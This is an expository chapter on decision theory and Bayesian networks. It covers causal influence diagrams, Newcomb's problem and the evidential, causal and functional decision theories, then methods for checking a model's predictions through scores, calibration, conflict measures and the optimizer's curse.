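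A bet on a fair coin shows the difference. The agent has a 1/2 chance of winning whether it bets on heads or tails, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to Win. But the bet does affect whether the agent wins, because on any given toss one bet wins and the other loses.

A diagram can also have an arrow where there is no effect. In another of Heckerman and Shachter's examples, a person decides whether to smoke and what to eat. Smoking affects lung cancer, diet affects the arteries, and a gene affects both lung cancer and the arteries. If the modeller leaves out the gene, the diagram needs an arrow from smoking to the arteries. Someone who gets lung cancer without smoking probably has the gene, so among people with lung cancer, whether they smoked carries information about their arteries. The arrow correctly represents this dependence, even though smoking does not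 affect the arteries.

Heckerman and Shachter define a *causal influence diagram* as one in which the agent's decisions cannot affect a node once we hold the values of its parents fixed. The short coin diagram doesn't meet this definition, because Win has no parents and still changes with the bet. Adding an arrow from the bet to Win corrects this. The diagram without the gene meets the definition, so the definition excludes diagrams that omit an effect but allows diagrams with unnecessary arrows.

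An ordinary influence diagram is enough for choosing an action. An agent betting on a coin toss needs to know only that either bet wins half the time. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* explains that the agent needs more information to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. If it bet on heads and lost, it would certainly have won with tails, but the ordinary diagram contains only the probability of 1/2.

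The same paper defines causes relative to the decisions under consideration. Someone might believe that changing a person's chromosomes at conception would alter the risk of breast cancer, but that a sex-change operation at birth would not. For that person, whether sex is a cause of breast cancer depends on which of the two decisions is under consideration. The paper also points out that judging whether an action sets only one variable requires causal knowledge. Giving someone a large sum of stolen money, and telling them it is stolen, is a poor way to find out whether wealth makes people happy, because for most people the gift would affect happiness directly as well as through wealth.

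Everitt and colleagues use "causal influence diagram" in a stronger sense, which requires the arrows to reflect the causal structure of the whole environment. The umbrella diagram would still be causal by Heckerman and Shachter's definition if we reversed the arrow between Weather and Forecast, because the decision affects neither. It would not be causal in the stronger sense, since forecasts don't cause rain. The stronger sense is useful for predicting how an agent would respond to changes in its surroundings, but an agent doesn't need it just to choose an action.

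### Why Spohn gives acts no probabilities

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has argued since the 1970s that leaving decisions without probabilities is a principle of rational choice, not just a convention for drawing diagrams. The principle also affects what an action can be evidence of.

In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn argues that an agent's model should leave out the probabilities of its own actions, mainly because the agent doesn't need them to choose. An agent chooses by comparing how good its options are, and Spohn knows of no decision rule that uses the probabilities of the options in this comparison. Even an agent that treats its action as evidence needs only the probability of each outcome given each action.

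Spohn argues that acts therefore have no parents in the agent's model, where "parents" means causes, because his graphs leave out information arcs. A node with parents needs probabilities for each combination of their values, and an act has none. In a causal graph, a node without parents is independent of everything except its descendants. An act can then be evidence only for its own effects, so conditioning on it and intervening on it give the same result.

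An obvious objection is that people often predict their own actions, and have more evidence for these predictions than anyone else. Spohn agrees that agents can predict their later actions, by predicting what they will then believe and want. The agent deciding whether to buy the forecast predicted its later action when it wrote its umbrella rule as a probability table. But Spohn says that a prediction of the choice the agent is making now follows from the decision and adds nothing to it. He also doesn't deny that actions have causes. An observer's graph can include arrows into the act, and deleting them gives the agent's graph.

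The argument seems convincing about the missing probabilities, but less so about the missing parents. An agent can hold that an outcome has probability 0.99 given one action and 0.01 given another without having any probability for the actions. To rule out such a dependence when the action doesn't cause the outcome, Spohn needs the standard theory that connects causal graphs with probabilities, and acknowledges that people may contest this step. Everitt, Leike and Hutter instead require the agent's model to give every action a probability above zero, because otherwise the agent could not condition on it.

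### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left it empty otherwise.

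| Choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. If the agent treats its choice as evidence, one-boxing makes it 99 percent likely that the million is there, and two-boxing makes it 1 percent likely:

- Take one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- Take both: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

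If the agent intervenes on its choice, the contents of the box don't depend on what it does. Let q be the probability that the million is there:

- Take one box: 1,000,000q
- Take both: 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 for any value of q. Conditioning, however, favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent, so the two methods can disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

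Maximum expected utility doesn't settle whether the agent's choice counts as evidence, because that depends on the diagram. A modeller who thinks the choice can't be evidence about the prediction draws no arrow between them, and the agent takes both boxes, but another who reads arrows only as probabilistic dependence can draw an arrow from the choice to the prediction, with 0.99 and 0.01 in the table, and the agent takes only one box. Heckerman and Shachter's framework excludes the second diagram. They prove that if a decision leaves a node unaffected, the node is probabilistically independent of the decision. But the proof assumes that an agent's choice carries no information about the state of the world, which one-boxers deny.

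The tickle defence doesn't remove the disagreement here, at least if the problem is set up carefully. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists the conditions the problem has to meet. One is that nothing the agent knows while deliberating, including its first inclination or its memory of the arguments, should change its estimate of how likely the predictor is to be right. Another is that the agent has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes.

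Philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's problem. Everitt, Leike and Hutter cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4 percent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 percent favoured taking one.

### Three theories on one graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the main decision theories as different operations on the same graph. Each variable in the graph has an extra parent, its *mechanism*, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Unlike an influence diagram, this graph assigns probabilities to decisions.

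In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule influences the choice. It also influences the prediction, because the predictor bases its prediction on what the agent is like. The payoff depends on the choice and the prediction. For an action a, observations e and a decision rule r, the theories calculate the following:

- **Evidential decision theory** uses E[U | a, e]. The agent conditions on its action. One-boxing is evidence of a one-boxing rule, and so of a full box.
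- **Causal decision theory** uses E[U | do(a), e]. The agent sets its action, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the action. The action then says nothing about the rule or the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes.
- **Functional decision theory** uses E[U | do(r)]. The agent sets its rule, which changes both the action and the prediction, so it takes one box.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2018, also differs in what it counts as an effect. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Physically, changing one copy's decision rule has no effect on the other. Functional decision theory treats the rule as an abstract program that both copies run, so a different rule would change how both behave.

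### When both boxes are transparent

The formula for functional decision theory contains no observations, which matters when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor put $1 million in the second box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose also that the agent sees the $1 million in the box.

An agent that conditions on what it sees now has a choice between a certain $1,000,000 and a certain $1,001,000. Its action can't be evidence about the contents of a box it is looking at. Evidential and causal decision theory therefore agree that it should take both. Under functional decision theory, the agent instead compares rules as if it hadn't yet looked:

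- Take both whatever it sees: 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000
- Take one box if the second is full, and both otherwise: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

The agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even though it can see both amounts.

With the weather forecast, the agent could find the best policy by choosing the best action for each observation separately, because its policy had no influence on how often each forecast occurred. Here, the chance of seeing a full box is 0.99 under one policy and 0.01 under the other, so choosing the best action for each observation no longer produces the best policy.

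The exact wording of the problem matters. If the predictor predicted only whether the agent would take one box, the agent could make every prediction wrong by following the rule "take one box only if the million is missing". MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor predict how the agent would respond to seeing a full box.

An *updateless* theory chooses a rule without conditioning on what the agent has seen. Evidential and causal decision theory also have updateless versions, and these help show which feature of a theory produces which result.

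| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| causal | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

When both boxes are transparent, an agent that ignores what it observes and chooses a whole rule will take only one box, even if it considers only ordinary physical causes. The abstract idea of a shared program matters only when the agent faces its copy. In that case, functional decision theory and updateless causal decision theory lead to different choices.

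### What speaks for each theory

The case for causal decision theory is that the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whether or not the money is already in the box. It also seems strange to choose an action for any reason other than its effects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter illustrate this with a parasite that makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. An agent would enjoy stroking a kitten, but people who stroke kittens are more likely to have the parasite. An agent that treats its action as evidence would leave the kitten alone, even though this wouldn't make it any healthier. The tickle defence may help, since an agent that has noticed how much it wants to stroke the kitten might learn nothing more about whether it has the parasite by doing so.

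Evidential decision theorists point out that agents who follow their theory almost always win a million dollars in Newcomb's problem, while agents who follow causal decision theory almost never do. Their theory also needs less information. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can estimate its probabilities by watching similar agents face the same problem. Estimating the probabilities for causal decision theory requires an experiment that assigns actions at random, in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen.

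The usual reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality, and a rational agent can't help that. Sjölander objects that both sides tend to say one theory does better than another without defining "better". Sjölander proposes judging a theory by what would happen if someone made a whole population follow it, for instance through education. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is a new one, *personal decision theory*, in which each agent chooses the action from which it estimates that it personally would get the most utility.

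When both boxes are transparent, the argument from results also counts against evidential decision theory. Agents who follow evidential or causal decision theory expect 11,000. Either kind would choose to bind itself in advance to take one box if it sees the million, because that would raise its expected winnings to 990,010. This is the main argument for functional decision theory, under which an agent acts as it would have wanted to bind itself, without needing a device to hold it to the plan. The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to turn down money it can see.

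A more basic difficulty with functional decision theory is that an agent needs to know what would be different if its program gave a different output, and no one has a general account of how to find that out, even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only ordinary probabilities and seems to disagree with functional decision theory only in problems that may not be well defined.

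Neal defends two-boxing differently, by asking how the predictor could work. A moderately accurate predictor could be built with present technology from statistical patterns in how people choose, and Neal argues that anyone facing one should take both boxes. Near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the person deciding can't tell whether they are the original or the simulation, and one-boxing in the simulation causes the predictor to fill the box. Suppose they consider both equally likely and want the original to get the money. One-boxing then causes an expected gain of 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000, compared with 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 for taking the extra box, so causal decision theory favours one-boxing in this case.

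This makes the disagreement look smaller than the standard account suggests, but it depends on a view of consciousness that many people reject. It also doesn't explain the case of the copied program, because neither copy simulates the other.

For most problems that people model with influence diagrams, intervening is the safer method, because nobody is predicting whether the agent will take its umbrella, and the main danger is mistaking a pattern in the records for an effect of the treatment. The choice of theory matters more for agents that others can copy or inspect. MacDermott and colleagues point out that people are rarely in this position but AI systems could often be, since their code and weights can be duplicated.

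### Spohn's later argument for one box

After decades as a committed two-boxer, Spohn (2012) argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that a causal decision theorist should take one box. He separates the decision, which is a state of mind, from the action that follows it.

The *toxin puzzle*, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983, is a simpler case. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make them ill for a few hours. A brain scan will check the intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether they drink. They know they will have no reason to drink at noon, so they seem unable to form the intention. Spohn answers that the decision made before midnight causes both the scan result and the drinking. Since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness, the rational decision is to drink and not to reconsider.

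Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way. The decision to one-box causes the action and also influences the prediction, because the predictor can observe what the agent has decided. Every arrow is causal in the ordinary sense. If we remove the decision, the reduced graph has an arrow from the action to the prediction. This arrow represents only their common cause, the decision, although it looks like backward causation. The action still has no parents, so Spohn keeps the earlier principle.

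This claim is narrower than evidential decision theory, because it counts an action as evidence only when the decision behind it is the common cause of the action and the outcome. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless. Spohn thinks that someone with the desire may as well smoke, because abstaining wouldn't change their genes. If the desire caused the cancer, Spohn thinks a rational person would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

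In the usual story, the agent first hears about the boxes after the predictor has filled them, so its decision seems to come too late to influence their contents. Spohn replies that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people have beliefs they have never thought about. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of the account, and Neal objects that people can reconsider a view they already hold and reach a different conclusion. The toxin case seems stronger because the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision.

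### When the agent has news about its own choice

In an influence diagram, the agent can't observe the results of a decision before making it. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern asks what would happen if the agent learned about those results beforehand anyway, for example from an oracle.

Stern represents an option as an extra node, the intervention, with an arrow into the action. The agent conditions on this node instead of on the action. Suppose again that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The intervention and the gene both have arrows into the action, so the action is a collider on the path between them. Choosing to smoke is therefore no evidence about the gene as long as the agent knows nothing about what it will do. If the agent learns something about its action or the action's results, the path opens, and its choice can become evidence about the gene even though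 it is intervening.

Versions of causal decision theory differ on what to do in such cases. In one of Stern's examples, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells someone who would enjoy smoking that their lungs will blacken. Some versions imply that the person should still abstain because smoking would raise the chance of cancer, while others imply that they should smoke because the harm is already certain. To resolve this, Stern proposes a new way of updating on this kind of evidence.

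Colliders also produce versions of Newcomb's problem that have no predictor. Stern imagines a planet where each of two genes makes people short. One gene also disposes them to smoke, and the other disposes them to get lung cancer. Muggsy knows he is short and would find smoking unpleasant. If he doesn't smoke, he is less likely to have the smoking gene, so the cancer gene becomes a more likely explanation of his height. Treating his action as evidence therefore gives him a reason to smoke, although smoking would not protect him from cancer.

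### Whether decision nodes should be special

All these disputes concern what a decision node is, and one can object to treating it as a separate type of node. An agent is part of the world it models, and other people can predict its actions or learn from them. Drawing its choices as squares suggests instead that its actions are not ordinary events and that it stands outside that world.

On this view, an influence diagram is an ordinary Bayesian network, except that the probability tables for decisions must satisfy an optimality condition. The condition could be evidential or causal, and the graph doesn't show which, so whoever solves the diagram has to be told. A better formalism would let us recognise an agent from the structure of the graph, without first labelling some of the nodes as choices.

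No such formalism is in general use, and the label is useful for marking where the modeller expects someone to consider the options before acting. Anyone who knows a thermostat's setting can treat its switching as a chance node with a very simple table. But to predict whether a person will take an umbrella, we usually have to work out how they would think about it, and the square is a reminder to do that.

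## Checking predictions against outcomes

Under maximum expected utility, the agent's task ends once it has chosen an action, so the rule doesn't use what the agent learns by evening about whether it rained. But the choice relied on a 0.72 chance of rain, which came from tables that may be wrong. To check its predictions, the agent can compare what happened at each chance node with the probabilities the model gave beforehand for the chosen action.

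The agent's action doesn't affect the prediction for Weather, but it does affect the one for Soaked. After a rainy forecast, the model's predicted chance of a soaking is 0.72 if the agent leaves the umbrella and 0 if it takes it. An agent that took the umbrella and stayed dry should compare this result with the 0, because using the 0.72 would make it count an expected result as a surprise.

### What a single outcome shows

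Suppose the forecast is rainy but the day turns out dry. The model gave this a probability of 0.28, so it should happen after about 28% of rainy forecasts, and one such day does not refute the model. A single outcome can refute a model only if the model ruled it out. For example, this model rules out getting soaked under the umbrella, so that outcome would refute it.

A run of outcomes can show much more. If the 0.72 is right and the days are independent, the probability of exactly k wet days after ten rainy forecasts is

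P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.72ᵏ × 0.28¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from ten. The agent should expect about seven wet days. If it sees only three, the relevant figure is the probability of three or fewer, which is about 0.7 percent. The probability of one exact count would be a poor guide, because even the most likely count, seven, has only a 26 percent chance. Ten days from the same dry spell would be weaker evidence, since they aren't independent.

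A good decision can have a worse outcome than a bad one. After a rainy forecast, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 56 and leaving it has 28. If the day turns out dry, the agent that took its umbrella gets 20 and a neighbour who left theirs gets 100. The neighbour still made the worse decision if both had the same information and utilities. If the agent judged its choices by their results, it would regret taking the umbrella after 28 percent of rainy forecasts, and it would do worse on average if it changed its habits each time. It learns more by checking whether its probabilities were right.

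### Scoring each prediction

The *logarithmic score* measures how surprising an outcome was:

S = −log P(what happened)

Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a wet day after a prediction of 0.72 scores 0.33 and a dry day scores 1.27. An outcome given zero probability scores infinity. A forecaster gets the lowest average score by stating the true probability. For example, if the true chance of rain after a rainy forecast were 0.46, as with the cautious station described earlier, an agent that predicted 0.72 would average 0.84, while one that predicted 0.46 would average 0.69.

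To judge whether a total score is too high, the agent compares it with the total that its own model predicts. Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson (2021), in *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package*, give the standard formula:

Z = (total score − expected total) / √(sum of the variances)

Each prediction of 0.72 has an expected score of 0.72 × 0.33 + 0.28 × 1.27 = 0.59 and a variance of 0.18. For three wet days in ten, the total score is 9.90 and the expected total is 5.93, so Z = 3.97 / √1.80 ≈ 3.0. If the model is right and there are many predictions, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution and falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only 5 percent of the time. Ten predictions are few for this approximation, but a Z of 3.0 agrees with the exact calculation that something is probably wrong. The single dry day has a Z of 1.6, which is inside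 the range.

Z can also be too low. Ten wet days out of ten would give −1.97, a sign that the agent's probabilities are too cautious. An agent that always predicts 0.5 can never fail this test, because each prediction scores 0.69 whether or not it rains, so the total always equals the expected total. It would have to count the wet days instead.

### Calibration

An agent's predictions are *calibrated* if events it gives a probability of 0.72 happen 72 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes two guarantees for an agent that acts on calibrated predictions. "No surprises" means that the average result matches the expected one, and "no regrets" means that no other way of turning those predictions into actions would do better on average.

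The cautious station breaks both guarantees. After a rainy forecast, the agent expects 56 from taking the umbrella but gets 43 on average, while leaving it would have brought 54. If the true chance of rain were 0.6, the agent would average 50 instead of 56, but taking the umbrella would still be the right choice. An error in the table may therefore do no harm to one agent but lead another, with different utilities, to choose the wrong action. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states more generally that predictions are perfectly calibrated if and only if no decision maker who trusts them could gain by swapping one action for another, whatever their options and utilities.

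Calibration is a minimal requirement. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) describes a forecaster who predicts 0.3 every day in a place where it rains on 30 percent of days. This forecaster is calibrated but nearly useless. The umbrella agent would get an expected utility of 70 by relying on these predictions and 77 by using the real forecast. The logarithmic score, where lower is better, reflects the difference, averaging 0.61 for the constant prediction and 0.44 for predictions based on the forecast.

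An agent has to check its calibration in a separate step, outside its model, because conditioning alone can't reveal poor calibration. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that an agent whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must be certain that its predictions will be calibrated in the long run. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains that such an agent may learn something about the sequence of events from poor calibration, but will never change its method of inference because of it. *On Individual Risk* (2014) concludes from the same theorem that if calibration does fail in the long run, the failure discredits the agent's whole probability distribution, because an event that the agent was sure of has not happened.

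### Finding the table that is wrong

A poor total score doesn't show which table is at fault, so analysts compute Z for parts of the model. Leonelli and colleagues describe three such monitors:

- A *marginal node monitor* scores the predictions for one node, ignoring everything else observed in the same case.
- A *conditional node monitor* scores the predictions for a node given the other observations in that case.
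- A *parent-child monitor* scores a node only in cases where its parents have one particular combination of values.

The cautious station forecasts rain on too many dry days. Suppose the agent records each forecast only as rainy or not. Rainy forecasts come on 39 percent of days instead of 25 percent, and the marginal monitor for Forecast would take about 37 days, on average, to pass 1.96. The parent-child monitor for forecasts on dry days would pass it after about nine dry days, or about two weeks in total. The monitors for Weather and for forecasts on wet days would stay normal, so the agent could trace the fault to the dry-weather row of the Forecast table.

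Wilkerson and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs*, applied these monitors to a four-node network for a five-year study of families in Christchurch, New Zealand.

| Node | Marginal Z | Conditional Z |
|---|---|---|
| social background | 1.71 | 0.17 |
| economic status | 0.58 | −1.56 |
| stressful life events | 2.95 | 2.45 |
| child admitted to hospital | 0.34 | −0.45 |

Only the life-events node failed. Its parent-child monitors showed that the network fitted especially badly for families with both low social and low economic status. Leonelli and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of 392 women tested for diabetes, where a network predicted poorly for women with low blood glucose and a high body mass index.

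False alarms are to be expected with many monitors. Even in a correct model with 20 monitors, on average one will be outside the range at any given time. The Christchurch result is more convincing than a single stray value because both monitors for the node failed, though the two are not independent.

The agent also has to make each prediction before it learns from the outcome. If it saw three wet days in ten, set the probability in its table to 0.3 and then tested the table on the same ten days, the table would fit perfectly. The monitors avoid this by predicting each case from earlier cases only. Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, note that the most widely used check in Bayesian statistics, the *posterior predictive check*, uses the data twice and so tends to miss real faults. One remedy they describe is to fit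 the model to part of the data and test it on the rest, which can take a lot of computation.

### Surprise within a single case

The methods so far need a series of predictions, but a doctor with one patient and thirty test results needs to know whether the model fits this patient. The probability of getting exactly those results is always low when there are many of them, even if the model fits, so a low probability doesn't show that the model is wrong. *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (Laskey, 1990) gives the example of ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. The most likely sequence is ten heads, which has a probability of only 0.35.

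In 1976, J. D. F. Habbema proposed a *surprise index*, which is the total probability of all results that are no more probable than the one observed. Ten heads has an index of 1, so it is not surprising. A sequence with a single tail, say on the third toss, has a probability of only 0.04 but an index of 0.65. In the umbrella problem, a dry day after a rainy forecast has an index of 0.07 + 0.045 = 0.115, and a wet day after a sunny forecast, the least likely of the six combinations, has an index of 0.045.

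Habbema suggested treating a case as suspect below a threshold somewhere between 1 and 10 percent. The drawback is that the index requires the probability of every possible combination of results, and thirty yes-or-no tests have about a billion. (Some software uses the same name for a different quantity. In *bayprior* (2026), the surprise index is the distance between the observed data and the prior mean, in prior standard deviations.)

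### When findings conflict with each other

Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, proposed a measure that is much cheaper to compute. For two findings x and y,

conf(x, y) = log₂ [P(x) × P(y) / P(x, y)]

and further findings add further factors. If the findings come from a case that the model covers, they should usually support each other, so that they are more likely together than they would be if they were independent. The measure is then negative. A positive value means that the findings fit together worse than unrelated ones would.

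A rainy forecast has a conflict of log₂(0.25 × 0.3 / 0.18) = −1.3 with a wet day and +1.3 with a dry day. The agent can also use the measure before it acts or sees the weather. If one station forecasts sun and an independent station with the same table forecasts rain, the conflict is +0.8.

Jensen and colleagues illustrate the measure with a story about Sherlock Holmes. Holmes has a burglar alarm that earthquakes sometimes set off, so he installs a seismometer in his house with a line to his office. The seismometer registers 0 for no vibration, 1 for small vibrations, as from a passing car or an earthquake, and 2 for larger ones, as from a major earthquake or someone walking about the house. When Dr Watson calls to say that the alarm is ringing, Holmes checks the seismometer and sees that it reads 0.

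Neither a burglar nor an earthquake explains these two findings well. But if Holmes enters both, the network still returns probabilities for burglary and earthquake, with no sign that they are suspect. It would reveal a problem only if the combination were impossible. The conflict between the findings is 4.5, which means they are about 23 times less likely together than if they were independent. Habbema's index for the same findings is 3 percent, so both measures indicate that the case is unusual.

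The measure is cheap because the software has each P(x) before any evidence arrives and obtains P(x, y) as a by-product of conditioning. It also splits into parts. For four findings,

conf(x, y, u, v) = conf(x and y, u and v) + conf(x, y) + conf(u, v)

so an analyst can trace a large total to the group of findings responsible.

The researchers tested this on part of MUNIN, a large network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders. They asked its builder, Steen Andreassen, for a complete set of normal findings for one muscle in the hand. To their surprise, the conflict was 23.3, and they traced it to a particular group of findings by looking at its parts. Andreassen then saw that he had given them a value of 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5. Typical findings for a patient with a muscle disease gave large negative values, as they should.

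The test is small but persuasive, because nobody had planted the error. It also shows that the measure can't distinguish a false finding from a faulty model, since here the model was sound and the input was wrong.

### How large a conflict has to be

Jensen and colleagues left open how seriously to take a particular positive value. Laskey (1991), in *Conflict and Surprise*, shows that a positive value alone means little. In one of Laskey's examples, the conflict is positive 55 percent of the time even though the model is correct. In the umbrella problem, the conflict between forecast and weather is positive on about a quarter of days. Laskey also proves how rare large values are.

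The proof treats the conflict measure as a comparison between two models. One is the agent's model, and the other is a deliberately simple rival in which all the findings are independent. Laskey's theorem covers any rival chosen in advance. If the agent's model is correct, the probability that the rival beats it by more than K bits, meaning that

log₂ [P_rival(findings) / P_model(findings)] > K

is less than 2⁻ᴷ.

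To see why, collect all the results to which the rival gives more than 2ᴷ times the model's probability. The rival's probabilities for these results add up to at most 1, so the model's add up to less than 1/2ᴷ.

A conflict as large as Holmes's 4.5 thus has a probability of at most 4.4 percent if the model is correct. A conflict of 23.3 has a probability of less than one in ten million. The theorem also applies to the three wet days in ten. Let the rival be that the forecast says nothing about the weather, so that every day has a 0.3 chance of rain. It beats the agent's model by

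3 × log₂(0.3/0.72) + 7 × log₂(0.7/0.28) = 5.5 bits

By the theorem, the probability of this is at most 2.3 percent, and the exact figure is the 0.7 percent found earlier. The bound is loose, but it can be calculated without listing the possible results. The rival model has to be fixed beforehand, because anyone can describe a model afterwards that predicted exactly what happened.

None of these percentages is the probability that the model is wrong. That also depends on how much the agent trusted the model to begin with. In Laskey's framework,

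odds that the model fails = prior odds × P(findings | alternative) / P(findings | model)

The 5.5 bits correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 44 against the agent's table. If the agent was 99 percent sure of its table and the only alternative was a worthless forecast, it should now give that alternative a probability of 31 percent. If it was only 90 percent sure, the probability should be 83 percent. The true alternative is usually unknown, so Laskey uses a simple stand-in for it to decide when to start looking for a better model.

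The rival model has to fit well when the real model fails, and a model that treats the findings as independent doesn't always do so. *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (Kim and Valtorta, 1995) describes a fictitious network for breast and liver cancer in which age, gender and alcohol affect the risks. For a patient with a positive breast examination, a positive X-ray and diabetes, the network gave the findings a probability of 0.039. The independent model gave 0.023, so the conflict measure was negative. A second rival, which kept the diseases but dropped age, gender and alcohol, gave 0.055, which made the measure positive and raised an alert. But by Laskey's theorem this is weak evidence against the network, because a correct model could give the findings a probability that much lower than a rival's up to 70 percent of the time. Kim and Valtorta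 say that a positive value only warns the user that the model's assumptions may not suit the case.

### A rare case or a wrong model

A correct model will sometimes produce a large conflict because something rare has happened. Suppose Holmes's network also includes a flood, with a probability of 0.001, which could set off the alarm without shaking the house. The conflict between the alarm and the seismometer is still 4.5, even though the model now covers the case, because the flood is so unlikely.

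Jensen and colleagues give a test for whether a hypothesis H can explain a conflict. Adding H to the findings changes the conflict as follows:

conf(findings, H) = conf(findings) − log₂ [P(H | findings) / P(H)]

H explains the conflict if the result is negative, which happens when the findings have raised the log probability of H, in bits, by more than the conflict.

Holmes looks out of the window and sees that it is pouring. The probability of a flood rises to 0.84, so the log ratio is log₂(0.84/0.001) = 9.7. Jensen and colleagues print 5.6, which doesn't follow from these probabilities. It corresponds to a posterior of about 0.05, which may be the probability of a flood given only the alarm and the seismometer. Both values exceed 4.5, so a flood can explain the conflict either way.

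The difference still matters for what Holmes should believe. At a probability of 0.05, the flood is a possible explanation but probably false. The rain makes it the probable explanation, because rain is a separate observation that a flood would make more likely. Laskey likewise recommends looking for independent evidence of the rare cause. Without such evidence, a modeller could explain away any conflict by adding enough rare causes.

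An earlier version of MUNIN included a general "other" cause to cover unforeseen cases. Nobody could say what probabilities to give it without knowing what it stood for, so the builders ended up feeding the network conflicting data and adjusting the tables until "other" became probable in the right cases.

If no rare cause fits and the findings are accurate, the agent has reason to change its tables or its graph. Laskey warns against doing this too readily, since every model is an approximation and an agent that revised its model after each surprise would never act. Passing all these checks doesn't prove a model true, because a false model can predict everything the agent happens to observe.

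### Why chosen actions disappoint

An agent can also compare the utility it expected from its actions with the utility it got. It should expect to get less than it predicted, even if none of its estimates is biased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

Suppose three options all have a true value of 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of three such estimates averages 0.85. The agent therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. This average gap grows with the number of options, to 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

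Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the expected gap is never negative. Let V be an estimate and μ a true value, let c be the option chosen and b the option that is truly best. Then

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as c, and the second holds because c has the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, so the last term averages zero and the first term averages zero or more.

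The gap shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the agent then picks the best one more often. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced the figures for three options whose true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ.

| Δ | Gap as first published | Corrected gap | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
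| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Choosing the highest estimate adds no bias if an error raises or lowers every estimate by the same amount. For the umbrella agent, however, overestimating the chance of rain makes taking the umbrella look better and leaving it look worse. Suppose the true chance is 8/15, where both actions are worth 46.7, and the agent's estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. When it is too high, the agent takes the umbrella and expects 51.7. When it is too low, the agent leaves the umbrella and expects 56.7. On average, the agent expects 54.2 but gets 46.7.

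The agent in this example loses nothing by its choice, since both actions are equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes how far the estimate for the chosen option exceeds its true value from *regret*, which is how much better the best option would have been. A blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), makes a similar point about decision trees. Picking the better-looking action at each decision can be sensible, but using the same estimates to value the whole tree makes it look too valuable. An agent deciding whether to pay for a forecast would have this problem if its tables came from only a few records.

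The curse does not contradict the "no surprises" guarantee, because that guarantee is for calibrated predictions and these are only unbiased. Unbiased estimates of a given true value average out to that value, but calibration requires that whenever the agent gives a particular estimate, the outcomes average out to it. In the example, rain follows 53 percent of the time whether the agent says 63 percent or 43 percent.

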